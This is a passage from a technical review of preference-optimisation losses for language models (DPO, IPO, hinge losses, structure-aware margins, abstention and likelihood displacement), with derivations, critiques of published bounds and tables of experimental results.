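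The formula is accurate when $\beta K$ is large. At $K=50$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, it gives 43.1, compared with 43.3 from the equation. Because language models have very large score ranges, Mohri and Zhong conclude that the margin should be as large as stable optimisation allows. But a DPO policy that scores one response in a pair 43 above the other has changed the odds between them by a factor of more than $10^{18}$, and the bound includes no penalty for that change.

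The improvement also depends on holding $\varepsilon$ fixed, which favours large margins. A tied model starts with a loss of $\Phi(-\gamma)$, which is 2.13 at margin 2 and 0.69 at margin zero. Reaching a regret of 0.05 therefore requires removing a larger fraction of the starting loss at the larger margin. If training instead always leaves a regret equal to 7% of the starting loss, the regret term is 0.07 at every margin while the approximation gap still grows, so the best margin is zero. Which assumption is more realistic depends on how optimisation behaves, which the theory does not cover.

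### The margin-capacity profile

To compare losses, Mohri and Zhong set the regret to zero and look at what remains when the score range is limited. The *margin-capacity profile* of a loss is

$$\rho_\Phi(\gamma,K)=\frac{\Phi(K-\gamma)}{\Phi(-\gamma)},$$

which is the last term of $B(\gamma)$. It is the best ranking guarantee available to a perfectly trained model on unanimous pairs if no score difference can exceed $K$.

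For the polynomial hinge with $\gamma>K$, the numerator is $(1+\gamma-K)^k$ and the denominator is $(1+\gamma)^k$, so

$$\rho_k(\gamma,K)=\Big(1-\frac{K}{1+\gamma}\Big)^k.$$

When $\gamma$ is well above $K$, both arguments fall where the DPO loss is nearly linear, so $\rho\approx1-K/\gamma$. With $K=5$, $\beta=1$ and a margin of 10, the profile is 0.50 for DPO, $(6/11)^2\approx0.30$ for the squared hinge and $(6/11)^3\approx0.16$ for the cubic hinge. The hinge profiles are powers of a number below 1, so a higher power gives a smaller profile.

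Mohri and Zhong conclude that the cubic hinge is strictly better than IPO, and IPO strictly better than DPO. Their arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is much too broad.

The comparison keeps the margin above the score range, but a smaller margin is possible. With $K=5$ and a margin of 2, the model can easily exceed the margin. The profile is then 0.02 for DPO and exactly zero for every polynomial hinge, including the ordinary hinge with its straight tail, so the tail no longer distinguishes the hinge losses. DPO's 0.02 at a margin of 2 is also a better guarantee than the cubic hinge's 0.16 at a margin of 10.

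Even for margins above $K$, the ranking of the losses depends on the units, because the hinge threshold of 1 is arbitrary. If we raise it to 20 and keep $K=5$ and the margin at 10, the profile becomes $(25/30)^2\approx0.69$ for the squared hinge and 0.58 for the cubic, both worse than DPO's 0.50.

Disagreement among raters can also change the order. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for pairs on which raters split 80 to 20, where a perfect ranker has an error of 0.20.

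| Lowest normalised loss, $K=5$ | Unanimous, $\gamma=2$ | Unanimous, $\gamma=10$ | Unanimous, $\gamma=100$ | 80–20 split, $\gamma=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO ($\beta=1$) | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Squared hinge | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Cubic hinge | 0 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

When raters disagree on the labels, the cubic hinge goes from best to worst. Its steep tail penalizes not only mistakes but also correct rankings whenever a rater in the minority supplied the label, so the best model under this loss has smaller score differences. With unlimited scores, the order at margin 10 reverses entirely, with values of 0.44 for DPO, 0.64 for the squared hinge and 0.71 for the cubic hinge.

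The column for $\gamma=100$ is relevant to Mohri and Zhong's comparison of polynomial hinges with bounded losses, which level off on badly misranked pairs and are popular for their robustness to wrong labels. They prove that the profile of any bounded loss tends to 1 as the margin grows. Their formula gives the same limit for polynomial hinges of every degree, because $\rho_k$ tends to 1 as $K/(1+\gamma)$ tends to zero, although they say that this profile decays to zero. The profile of a bounded loss approaches 1 faster. For the loss $1-\sigma(u)$, it is already 0.99 at $K=5$ and a margin of 10.

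### IPO's loss is not a squared hinge

Mohri and Zhong bring IPO into the hierarchy by treating its loss as similar to the squared hinge. This approximation is accurate while every score difference is below the target. Above the target, the squared hinge stays at zero but the IPO loss rises again. Tang and colleagues list the two losses separately in their catalogue, where they call the squared hinge the truncated quadratic and present it as a possible basis for a new method.

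When the margin exceeds $K$, no score difference can reach the target, so the distinction has no effect. The claimed order holds for IPO only in this regime. Elsewhere, the distinction can matter a great deal. At $\beta=1$, a correctly ranked pair with $u=5$ has an IPO loss 81 times that of a tie, so on a dataset of such pairs the bound would be 81 even though the ranking is perfect.

A well-trained IPO model would avoid $u=5$, but it can't always meet its target on every pair. In the earlier example of A, B, Y and X, where IPO puts B ahead of A despite unanimous raters, the lowest normalised IPO loss is 0.037. That guarantees an error of at most 3.7%, and the actual error is 1%. Changing $\beta$ or adding a margin doesn't lower this loss, because both only rescale the target. With unlimited scores, the squared hinge reaches zero loss on the same data and ranks every pair correctly.

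The margin-capacity profile doesn't reflect this failure because it is defined one pair at a time. On any single pair, IPO can hit its target exactly, so its approximation gap is zero. The whole 0.037 comes from the minimisability gap, which is not part of the profile.

### The experiment on Anthropic's preference data

Mohri and Zhong test the hierarchy on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness from the AI company Anthropic. They use a margin of 1 and fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The rank, which limits the size of those matrices, is 8. Over five runs, the final ranking accuracy was:

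| Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DPO | 71.6% ± 1.1 |
| IPO | 94.5% ± 0.8 |
| Cubic hinge | 99.7% ± 0.3 |

The order matches the prediction, and the differences are far larger than the variation between runs. Their meaning depends on whether accuracy was measured on training or held-out pairs, which Mohri and Zhong do not specify. They do specify test splits in their table for another dataset, UltraFeedback.

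99.7% is hard to believe for held-out pairs, because the labels in HH-RLHF are too noisy. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared the human labels with the rankings of eight strong reward models. All eight models disagreed with the label on 7.1% of pairs, and at most three agreed with it on another 18.7%. Three annotators then re-examined samples of the data. Among the pairs where all eight models and most of the annotators disagreed with the original label, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% to plain labelling mistakes.

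A model would have to predict nearly all of these mistakes to score 99.7% on new pairs. The accuracy was therefore almost certainly measured on training pairs, where a model can memorise the mistakes. If the training pairs resemble the dataset as a whole, the model reproduces at least 95% of the labels that all eight reward models reject. Despite this close fit, it may rank new responses no better than the DPO model, or worse.

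DPO's 71.6% is close to the 74% of pairs on which at least half of the reward models agree with the human label. The DPO model may have learned the general pattern and left the odd labels misranked, because its loss has a nearly straight tail and a few misranked pairs add relatively little to it. The experiment doesn't test this, and held-out accuracy would be the obvious thing to report.

It is also unclear whether the experiment is about capacity. Mohri and Zhong interpret the cubic hinge result as showing that the model satisfied the margin almost everywhere. If so, the score range at rank 8 is larger than 1, the margin is below $K$, and the profile predicts no ranking among the hinge losses. They also mention a simpler explanation, that the cubic hinge produces larger gradients on pairs that violate the margin. On a tied pair with a margin of 1, its slope is $-12$, while the slope of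 the DPO loss never exceeds $\beta$ in size. Larger gradients would speed up training, at least with an optimiser sensitive to the scale of the loss, but would not make the model class richer.

### A different argument for the squared loss

There is better evidence in IPO's favour elsewhere. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, study how the choice of loss affects the policy and not only its rankings. Their benchmark is a policy $\pi^*$ whose score difference on every pair is the one that minimises the expected loss on that pair. They bound the KL divergence from $\pi^*$ to the trained policy $\pi$. Leaving out constant factors, the bound is

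$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)\big]\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{C\varepsilon}{c}}+e^{R}\,\frac{C\varepsilon}{c}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the surrogate regret, $R$ is a limit on the size of the score differences, $C$ measures how well the training responses cover those that $\pi^*$ would produce, and $c$ is the *curvature* of the loss.

Curvature matters because it turns a bound on regret into a bound on the error in the score differences. If the loss curves upwards by at least $c$ around the best score difference, a model that misses it by $d$ has a regret of at least $cd^2/2$. If the loss is almost flat, the score differences can be badly wrong even when the regret is small. The rest of the proof uses $C$ to carry this estimate over from the training responses to those of $\pi^*$, and turns errors in scores into a KL divergence.

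The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, whereas the curvature of the DPO loss, $\beta^2\sigma(\beta u)(1-\sigma(\beta u))$, shrinks exponentially as $u$ grows. Unanimous labels push $u$ towards infinity, so DPO training on such labels moves the model to where the bound is worst.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this on summarisation. They used the 770-million-parameter version of T5, a Google language model, which had already been fine-tuned on human-written summaries of online posts. They then trained it with each loss, trying three values of $\beta$ for each and using 0.1 for the logistic loss and 0.5 for the squared loss. A larger model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, compared the resulting summaries with those of the initial policy.

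Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first. With the logistic loss, summary quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared loss kept most of its gains. The log-probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses fell mildly with the squared loss and steeply with the logistic loss. Removing the reference policy from the squared loss made the results slightly but consistently worse.

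At the end of training, the average score difference was 73.2 for DPO and 4.7 for the squared loss. Agarwal and colleagues report curvatures of 0.00066 for DPO and 2.0 for the squared loss. These figures appear to measure curvature with respect to $\beta u$, but the theorem uses curvature with respect to $u$. Multiplying by $\beta^2$ gives about 0.0000066 and 0.5, which raises the squared loss's advantage from a factor of about 3,000 to about 76,000.

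The bound explains the direction of the result but not its size. With $R=73.2$, the factor $e^R$ is about $6\times10^{31}$, and even with perfect coverage the regret would have to be below roughly $10^{-37}$ to make the second term small. For the squared loss, a regret somewhat below 0.01 is enough. The DPO bound is useless at that point in training, but that doesn't prove the policy was bad, and the evidence that it was comes from the summaries.

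The two bounds also measure distance to different policies. For DPO under Bradley-Terry, $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy of the original KL-regularised problem. For the squared loss, it is a policy whose score differences are proportional to $2\eta-1$, which exists only if a single score function can produce all those differences. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the preference model behind the squared loss is less realistic than Bradley-Terry. IPO therefore has a better guarantee of getting close to its target, but there is less reason to assume that the target exists or is the right one.

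Their assumption fails for both losses if raters are unanimous and some prompt has three responses. The best score difference is then the same on all three pairs, $1/(2\beta)$ for IPO and $R$ for DPO, which violates the triangle condition. But the margin-capacity profile assumes unanimous raters, so the two arguments for the squared loss never apply to the same data when a prompt has more than two responses.

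The two explanations of why IPO does well also rely on different parts of its loss curve. Mohri and Zhong attribute it to the loss being steep on misranked pairs, and by their account the cubic hinge should do better still. Agarwal and colleagues instead attribute it to the loss keeping its curvature at large score differences and pulling them back. The squared and cubic hinges lack that advantage because they are flat beyond their threshold. Training the same model with IPO and with a squared hinge, then comparing the results on held-out pairs and text quality, would help to separate the explanations. If the squared hinge collapsed as DPO did, steepness on misranked pairs would not be what protects IPO.

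## Abstaining on similar responses, and margins that vary by pair

If no model in $H$ can separate two responses, a larger margin doesn't change that. Two proposals therefore treat pairs of near-identical responses differently. Ranking with abstention allows the model to leave them unranked, with a penalty, and structure-aware DPO lowers the margin on them.

### Ranking with abstention

Mao and colleagues fix a distance $d_0$ and a cost $c$. (They write $\gamma$ for the distance, but here $\gamma$ is a margin.) For two inputs $z$ and $z'$, the *abstention loss* is

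$$L_{\text{abs}}=\begin{cases}\text{the usual ranking error}, & \|z-z'\|>d_0,\\ c, & \|z-z'\|\le d_0.\end{cases}$$

Abstaining changes only the target loss. Training still minimises the ordinary surrogate on every pair. The model doesn't learn when to abstain, because that depends only on the distance between the inputs.

The section on equicontinuity gave the resulting bound for linear models with weights of norm at most $W$ and the hinge loss with threshold 1. With $t$ for the surrogate regret within $H$ plus its gap, the regret of the abstention loss plus its own gap is at most

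$$\frac{t}{\min(Wd_0,\,1)}.$$

For each pair, the proof compares the ranking error from a mistake with its surrogate regret. Let $D$ be the distance between the inputs and $\theta=|2\eta-1|$ the majority's lead. The available score differences run from $-WD$ to $WD$. A tie has an expected hinge loss of 1, and a wrong ranking has at least that much. The best member of $H$ achieves $1-\theta\min(WD,1)$. A mistake therefore adds $\theta$ to the ranking error and at least $\theta\min(WD,1)$ to the surrogate regret. If $D>d_0$, the ratio of the first to the second is at most $1/\min(Wd_0,1)$. If $D\le d_0$, every model incurs a loss of $c$, so the target regret is zero whatever the scores are.

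The negative theorem requires pairs whose score range shrinks to zero. The threshold removes this obstruction because every pair that still counts has a range of at least $Wd_0$. With $W=10$, the coefficient is 10 at $d_0=0.01$ and 1 at $d_0=0.1$, and raising the threshold further does not improve it. The same reasoning works for DPO, using the bound from the section on equicontinuity with $Wd_0$ as the smallest achievable difference.

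Mao and colleagues also cover ReLU networks with one hidden layer, replacing $W$ with $\Lambda W$, where $\Lambda$ limits the output weights. That version needs a small correction because their proof assumes that a network can reach every score difference up to $\Lambda WD$. With small biases, it may reach only half of that, and the coefficient can then double.

None of this covers language models. It is also unclear what abstention would mean for a policy, which has to produce a response. A reward model could abstain from comparing two paraphrases, but this would first require a distance between texts that guarantees a usable range of scores for any pair farther apart than the threshold.

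### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Mao and colleagues tested abstention on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, by ranking images according to their class number. They trained a 34-layer network with the exponential loss and measured distance by the largest difference in any pixel value. The table gives the average abstention loss on 10,000 random test pairs, over three runs.

| Cost $c$ | $d_0=0$ | $d_0=0.5$ | $d_0=0.7$ | $d_0=0.9$ |
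|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.33% | 8.33% | 8.25% | 8.54% |
| 0.3 | 8.33% | 8.35% | 9.73% | 20.41% |
| 0.5 | 8.33% | 8.36% | 11.20% | 32.28% |

Each entry is the error on ranked pairs plus $c$ times the share of unranked pairs, so two rows are enough to recover both. At $d_0=0.7$ the model abstains on about 7.4% of pairs and would have misranked about 11% of those, compared with 8.1% of the others. At $d_0=0.9$ it abstains on 59% of pairs and would have misranked just under 10% of those.

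Abstaining helps only when $c$ is below the error rate it avoids. At $d_0=0.7$, $c=0.1$ is barely low enough, and the improvement of 0.08 points is smaller than the variation between runs. Setting $c=0.5$, the expected error of a coin flip, makes the result nearly 3 points worse. Close pairs were therefore only moderately harder here, far from the total failure in the theorem's worst case. The 34-layer network is also outside the classes that the theorem covers.

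### Structure-aware margins

Mohri and Zhong keep every pair in the loss but let the margin grow with a distance $\Delta(y,y')$ between the responses. Their method, *structure-aware DPO* (SA-DPO), minimises the average of

$$\log\big(1+e^{-(\beta u-\tau\Delta(y,y'))}\big),$$

where $\tau>0$ sets the scale. We write $\Gamma=\tau\Delta(y,y')$ for the margin, which is in units of $\beta u$ instead of $u$. They suggest three distances:

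- one minus the cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings;
- normalised edit distance, for code and exact formatting;
- the gap between the rewards that a stronger "teacher" model gives the two responses.

Edit distance and the reward gap can disagree completely. Two programs that differ in one character have almost no edit distance, but only one may run, and a good teacher would give them very different rewards. Using the reward gap as the margin is close to an earlier method, ODPO, which Hu and colleagues describe as adding an offset because some preferences are stronger than others.

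Theorem 6.6 extends the uniform margin bound to varying margins. Write $\Phi(v)=\log(1+e^{-v})$, and divide the loss on each pair by its value at a tie:

$$\tilde\Phi=\frac{\Phi(\beta u-\Gamma)}{\Phi(-\Gamma)}.$$

The theorem then states that

$$R(h)-R^*(H)+M(H)\;\le\;R_{\tilde\Phi}(h)-R^*_{\tilde\Phi}(H)+M_{\tilde\Phi}(H)+A_\Gamma(H).$$

The approximation gap $A_\Gamma(H)$ is defined as it is for a uniform margin, with $\tilde\Phi$ as the normalised loss. The proof is also the same. The terms involving $H$ again cancel, leaving $R(h)\le R_{\tilde\Phi}(h)$.

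### The theorem's loss is not the SA-DPO loss

SA-DPO minimises $\Phi(\beta u-\Gamma)$ without dividing by $\Phi(-\Gamma)$. The division changes which pairs matter most. The last two columns of the table give the size of the slope at a tie, where training starts.

| Margin $\Gamma$ | Weight $1/\Phi(-\Gamma)$ | Slope, SA-DPO | Slope, theorem's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.44 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
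| 2 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.41 |

SA-DPO initially pushes hardest on pairs of responses that are far apart in meaning. Mohri and Zhong say that the theorem justifies this focus, but the theorem's loss is weighted to push hardest on near-synonyms.

Since $\Phi(-\Gamma)$ is at least $\log2$, the ranking error is at most 1.44 times the expected value of the loss that SA-DPO does minimise. But the bound for plain DPO has the same coefficient, and because margins are never negative, a model's DPO loss is never higher than its SA-DPO loss. The DPO bound is therefore at least as tight for every model.

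The paper's argument for varying margins is that the uniform bound has the coefficient $1/\Phi(-\Gamma_{\min})$, which "explodes" when the smallest margin $\Gamma_{\min}$ goes to zero. It doesn't. The coefficient tends to $1/\log2\approx1.44$. A uniform margin is also the same on every pair, so near-synonyms can't shrink it. A coefficient that depends on the smallest margin belongs to a method with varying margins and an unweighted loss, which is to say SA-DPO. (The coefficient $1/(\beta\gamma)$ from the theorem on enforced gaps does go to infinity, and that may be the source of the confusion.)

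Structure-aware margins don't get around the negative theorem either, because the approximation gap stays close to 1 on pairs that no model can separate.

### What a small margin does to synonyms

Mohri and Zhong motivate SA-DPO by arguing that a uniform margin makes a model "hallucinate" differences between synonyms. SA-DPO has a smaller margin than SimPO on similar pairs, but plain DPO has a margin of zero on every pair, so SA-DPO's margin is never smaller than DPO's. The paper describes standard DPO as pushing for a constant log-probability gap, but the DPO loss does not do this.

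A small margin also doesn't keep a score difference small. *GaugeVLM* (2026), a paper about teaching spatial relations to vision-language models, points out that the margin is a threshold, not a target. With one label per pair, the loss therefore pushes the scores of synonyms apart without limit, even at a margin of zero.

If the data show real disagreement, a uniform margin does less harm than the motivation suggests. When raters split evenly on a pair, the expected shifted loss is convex and symmetric around $u=0$, so a tie minimizes it at any margin. But a margin does exaggerate narrow majorities. For a 55–45 split at $\beta=1$, the score difference that minimizes the loss is 0.20 with no margin, 0.30 with a margin of 0.7 and 0.79 with a margin of 2.

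The better argument for SA-DPO is that pairs share limited capacity. *GaugeVLM* considers unanimous pairs whose score differences must add up to a fixed total, and shows that the loss without margins divides this total equally. Repeating the calculation with margins gives each pair its own margin plus an equal share of what is left. With two pairs, a total of 6 and $\beta=1$, DPO gives each pair a score difference of 3. SA-DPO, with a margin of 0 for the synonyms and 2 for the distinct pair, gives them differences of 2 and 4. Synonyms can end up closer together than under DPO, but only because other pairs have larger margins.

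### The synonym test

The 100 near-identical pairs from the section on equicontinuity came from a test of SA-DPO against DPO, with $\tau=5$ and five runs of each.

| | Final loss | Implicit margin | Implied preference for one synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1695 | 1.70 | 84.6% |
| SA-DPO | 0.003 | 6.32 | 99.8% |

Measured by implicit margin, SA-DPO separated the synonyms almost four times as far as DPO did. This contradicts Mohri and Zhong's interpretation of the lower loss, which is that SA-DPO relaxes the constraint on synonyms and so converges, while DPO stalls. The last column applies $\sigma$ to the implicit margin and shows that the SA-DPO model predicts a near-unanimous preference between two texts with the same meaning. DPO therefore did better if the aim is to avoid inventing differences.

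The objective is unlikely to explain SA-DPO's lower loss. At SA-DPO's implicit margin of 6.32, the DPO loss would be 0.0018, which is below SA-DPO's 0.003, so nothing in the DPO loss prevents a model from reaching that margin. SA-DPO's reported loss and implicit margin together imply a $\Gamma$ of about 0.5. If we treat the score difference as a free parameter under gradient descent with small steps, a $\Gamma$ of 0.5 would bring the implicit margin to about 2.05 in the time DPO takes to reach 1.70. Reaching 6.32 would take about 55 times as long. A $\beta$ seven or eight times larger would also be enough to reach 6.32, and Mohri and Zhong don't give $\beta$ for this test.

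The test's design also has two gaps. The paper describes it as a test of whether uniform margins cause instability, but neither method tested has a uniform margin. Every pair also consists of synonyms, so the experiment can't test the competition for capacity that might actually help SA-DPO.

### Ranking accuracy on real data

The experiments on real preference data are more favourable. For UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI model, Mohri and Zhong fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 20,000 examples with LoRA at rank 32. They chose SimPO's margin of 0.7 by grid search, then set $\tau\approx3.4$ to give SA-DPO the same average margin. They measured distance as the cosine distance between embeddings from a separate model, BGE-Large. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, a smaller mixed dataset. "Distinct" pairs are above the median distance and "similar" pairs are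 below it. All figures are test accuracies averaged over five runs.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, similar | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most similar 20% | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Argilla, distinct | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Argilla, similar | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

SA-DPO beats SimPO by 1.0 to 1.3 points in each half of both datasets. Standard deviations across runs are 0.3 to 0.6 points, so these small gains are probably real. They are about as large on distinct pairs as on similar ones.

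The gain of 5 points on the most similar pairs looks like the best evidence for the theory, but this subset accounts for SA-DPO's whole advantage over DPO on similar pairs, under either reading of the subset's size. If it is a fifth of all test pairs, it makes up two fifths of the similar half, and the averages imply accuracies on the rest of that half of 80.0% for DPO, 77.0% for SimPO and 75.7% for SA-DPO, which is the opposite order. If it is instead a fifth of the similar half, all three methods get between 74% and 75% on the rest.

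SA-DPO's margin is also closest to DPO's margin of zero there, yet SA-DPO is 11 points ahead. A relaxed constraint can't explain a lead over DPO, which has no constraint. Larger margins on distinct pairs may have changed weights that all pairs share, or the training settings may have differed. Mohri and Zhong report $\beta=1$ for SimPO and SA-DPO but give no value for DPO.

They also compared the Qwen models' answers on 200 conversational prompts, using PairRM, an automatic judge of response pairs. SA-DPO won 58.5% of comparisons against DPO. If the 200 prompts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 51.7% to 65.3%, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the result. But the appendix gives MT-Bench as the source of the prompts, and that benchmark has only 80, according to Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*. If the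 200 comparisons carried only as much information as 80 independent ones, the interval would be 47.7% to 69.3%, which includes 50%. Neither interval allows for variation between training runs. They also left SimPO out of this comparison, so the win rate doesn't show how much of the effect comes from varying the margin rather than from having one.

### Likelihood displacement

Pairs of similar responses cause another problem, which the ranking error doesn't measure. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies *likelihood displacement*, in which the preferred response becomes less likely during training even as the loss falls. The score difference still grows because the rejected response loses probability faster. The lost probability goes to other responses. Razin and colleagues call this benign if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic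 if they are much worse.

The preferred answer can lose probability even when training uses one prompt and one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained. Conflicting data can't be the cause, because there was only one training pair in each case.

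Their explanation is geometric. A language model scores each possible next word by the inner product of a hidden state with that word's vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state along the difference between their vectors, so whatever the two words share cancels. Suppose the vectors have one coordinate for positive or negative meaning and one for emphasis, with "No" at $(-1,0)$, "Never" at $(-1.2,0.5)$ and "Yes" at $(1,0)$. The hidden state then moves along $(0.2,-0.5)$, and the scores change in proportion to $-0.2$ for "No", $-0.49$ for "Never" and $+0.2$ for "Yes". "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both.

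For longer responses, let $S_w$ and $S_l$ be the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and rejected responses. Razin and colleagues derive the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score,

$$\text{CHES}=\langle S_w,S_l\rangle-\|S_w\|^2,$$

and predict more displacement when it is higher. They ranked UltraFeedback pairs by CHES and trained on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The order of the groups by CHES matched their order by displacement exactly. Edit distance did not predict displacement, and neither did the inner product of the two final hidden states.

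That matters for SA-DPO, since edit distance is one of its suggested distances. Razin and colleagues did not test embeddings from a separate model, which the UltraFeedback experiment used. Displacement occurs under plain DPO, where every margin is zero, so even with a better distance, reducing the margin on similar pairs to zero can't prevent it. Razin and colleagues also found displacement with IPO.

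Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe prompts. The models already refused often, so for more than 70% of prompts both responses in the pair were refusals. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on test prompts. A model can rank every pair of refusals correctly and still comply with the request, so even a guarantee of perfect ranking would not have prevented these drops.

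Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop in refusal rates. It also raised them more than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss did. Filtering still worked when up to 15% of the pairs were kept, but refusal rates fell again beyond that, so the fix requires discarding most of the pairs.

### Other remedies for displacement

Pal and colleagues had earlier linked the problem to small edit distances between paired responses and proposed DPO-Positive, which Hu and colleagues describe as DPO with an added factor that keeps log-likelihoods high on such pairs. Razin and colleagues' results are evidence against edit distance as the explanation, but DPO-Positive doesn't depend on that explanation.

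*DPO-Shift* (2025) also attributes the problem to similar responses, and multiplies the rejected response's reward by a factor between 0 and 1. To see why this helps, suppose both responses' log-ratios fall by 10. In DPO the two changes cancel, but with a factor of 0.95 the quantity inside the loss falls by $0.5\beta$, so the loss goes up. However, the loss no longer depends only on $u$, so the ranking bounds in the earlier sections don't carry over directly.

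Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, attribute the problem to the loss itself, which depends only on $u$ and so can stay the same while both responses become less likely. They split the DPO loss into a term that raises or lowers each response according to its win rate, and a regulariser that doesn't use the labels. Standard DPO computes the regulariser only on labelled responses. Their method, PRO, treats all other responses as one extra response and includes it in the regulariser. If an optimum exists, this determines the total probability of everything outside the data, so that probability can no longer grow unchecked. This explanation is compatible with the geometric one, because the loss permits both probabilities to fall and the geometry determines for which pairs they do.

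*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities drop sharply. If so, a distance between whole responses may be too coarse to locate the problem.

Researchers also disagree about whether to discard similar pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against filtering out pairs that are difficult or cause displacement, and instead uses a curriculum that accounts for difficulty during training. On UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B, its method outperformed DPO-Positive and DPO with an added likelihood term.

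### Which pairs should have the larger margin?

Several recent methods also vary the margin, but they disagree about which pairs should have a large one.

| Method | Larger margin for |
|---|---|
| SA-DPO | responses that differ more |
| $\gamma$-PO | pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide gap |
| AMaPO | pairs the model misranks |
| MADPO | pairs that are hard according to a reward model |

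$\gamma$-PO picks the margins that minimise the training loss plus a penalty that keeps them from becoming too unequal. Lowering the margin reduces the loss most where the score difference is small or negative, so those pairs end up with the smallest margins. Sun and colleagues see this as protection against ambiguous labels. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) does the opposite, giving misranked pairs a large margin and correctly ranked pairs none, in order to concentrate training on the misranked pairs. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) similarly raises the effective margin on hard pairs and lowers it on easy ones.

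$\gamma$-PO pushes less on a misranked pair, which is appropriate if the label is wrong. AMaPO pushes harder, which is appropriate if the label is right and the model hasn't learned it yet. The score difference alone can't distinguish the two cases.

Adding $\gamma$-PO's margins to SimPO raised Mistral-7B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts, from 20.7% to 22.9%. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.1% to 39.0%, although the uncontrolled rate rose by only one point. Deng and colleagues also report better ranking accuracy and benchmark results. When opposite rules both improve results, a benchmark gain is weak evidence for the theory behind either rule, and the same applies to SA-DPO.

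A margin is more clearly useful when it adds information that the labels lack. *GaugeVLM* shows that if labels are random and follow a Bradley-Terry-style model, the loss without margins already recovers the strength of each preference. If every label is certain, the loss contains no information about strength. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so they are close to the second case. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) adds strength information by learning margins from judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines margins based on preference strength with a scale learned for each prompt.

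The similarity of two responses is a poor measure of how strongly raters prefer one over the other. In the earlier example of two calculations that differ only in a minus sign, SA-DPO with an embedding or edit distance would set almost no margin, although raters would all prefer the correct one. *SP^2DPO* (2026) uses a language model to rate both how far apart the responses in each pair are and how confident it is that the preferred response is better. The minus-sign pair could then receive a low rating for distance and a high one for confidence. However, the prompt still instructs the rating model to count small differences weakly, so learning from such pairs would require giving more weight to confidence than to distance.

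## Guarantees about the policy instead of the ranking

Most of the guarantees so far concern which of two responses a model ranks higher. But people use a language model by sampling from it, and a policy can rank every pair correctly while barely differing from the reference. A policy that always produces the best response cannot be improved, no matter how it ranks the rest.

Several papers therefore define consistency by the policy that training produces. They differ on which policy training should produce, so they reach different conclusions about DPO.

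### When the class cannot express the true reward

Every policy $\pi$ defines a reward function, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. A restricted class can express only some reward functions, and the raters' true one may not be among them. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when the true reward is missing and raters follow Bradley-Terry, DPO picks the closest available reward in KL divergence, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. DPO does the same when preferences fit no single score.

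If the class contains the true reward, the distance is zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise the counts can decide everything. In their example, one prompt has three responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, for an average reward of 1. The trained policy has a single parameter:

$$\pi_\theta\;\propto\;\big(e^{\theta},\ e^{-\theta},\ 1\big).$$

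A positive $\theta$ shifts probability from $y_2$ to $y_1$, and a negative $\theta$ does the reverse. Since $y_3$ always stays in the middle, no $\theta$ gives the true order $y_2, y_1, y_3$.

Under Bradley-Terry, $y_2$ beats $y_1$ 73% of the time, $y_1$ beats $y_3$ 73% of the time, and $y_2$ beats $y_3$ 88% of the time. The table shows the DPO solution for two sets of comparison counts. The published values match $\beta=1$. We calculated the last two columns.

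| Counts (1–2, 2–3, 1–3) | DPO's $\theta$ | Policy | Average reward | Ranking error if $\theta>0$ | Ranking error if $\theta<0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 47%, 21%, 32% | 0.895 | 35.8% | 64.2% |
| 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 1.17 | 62.7% | 37.3% |

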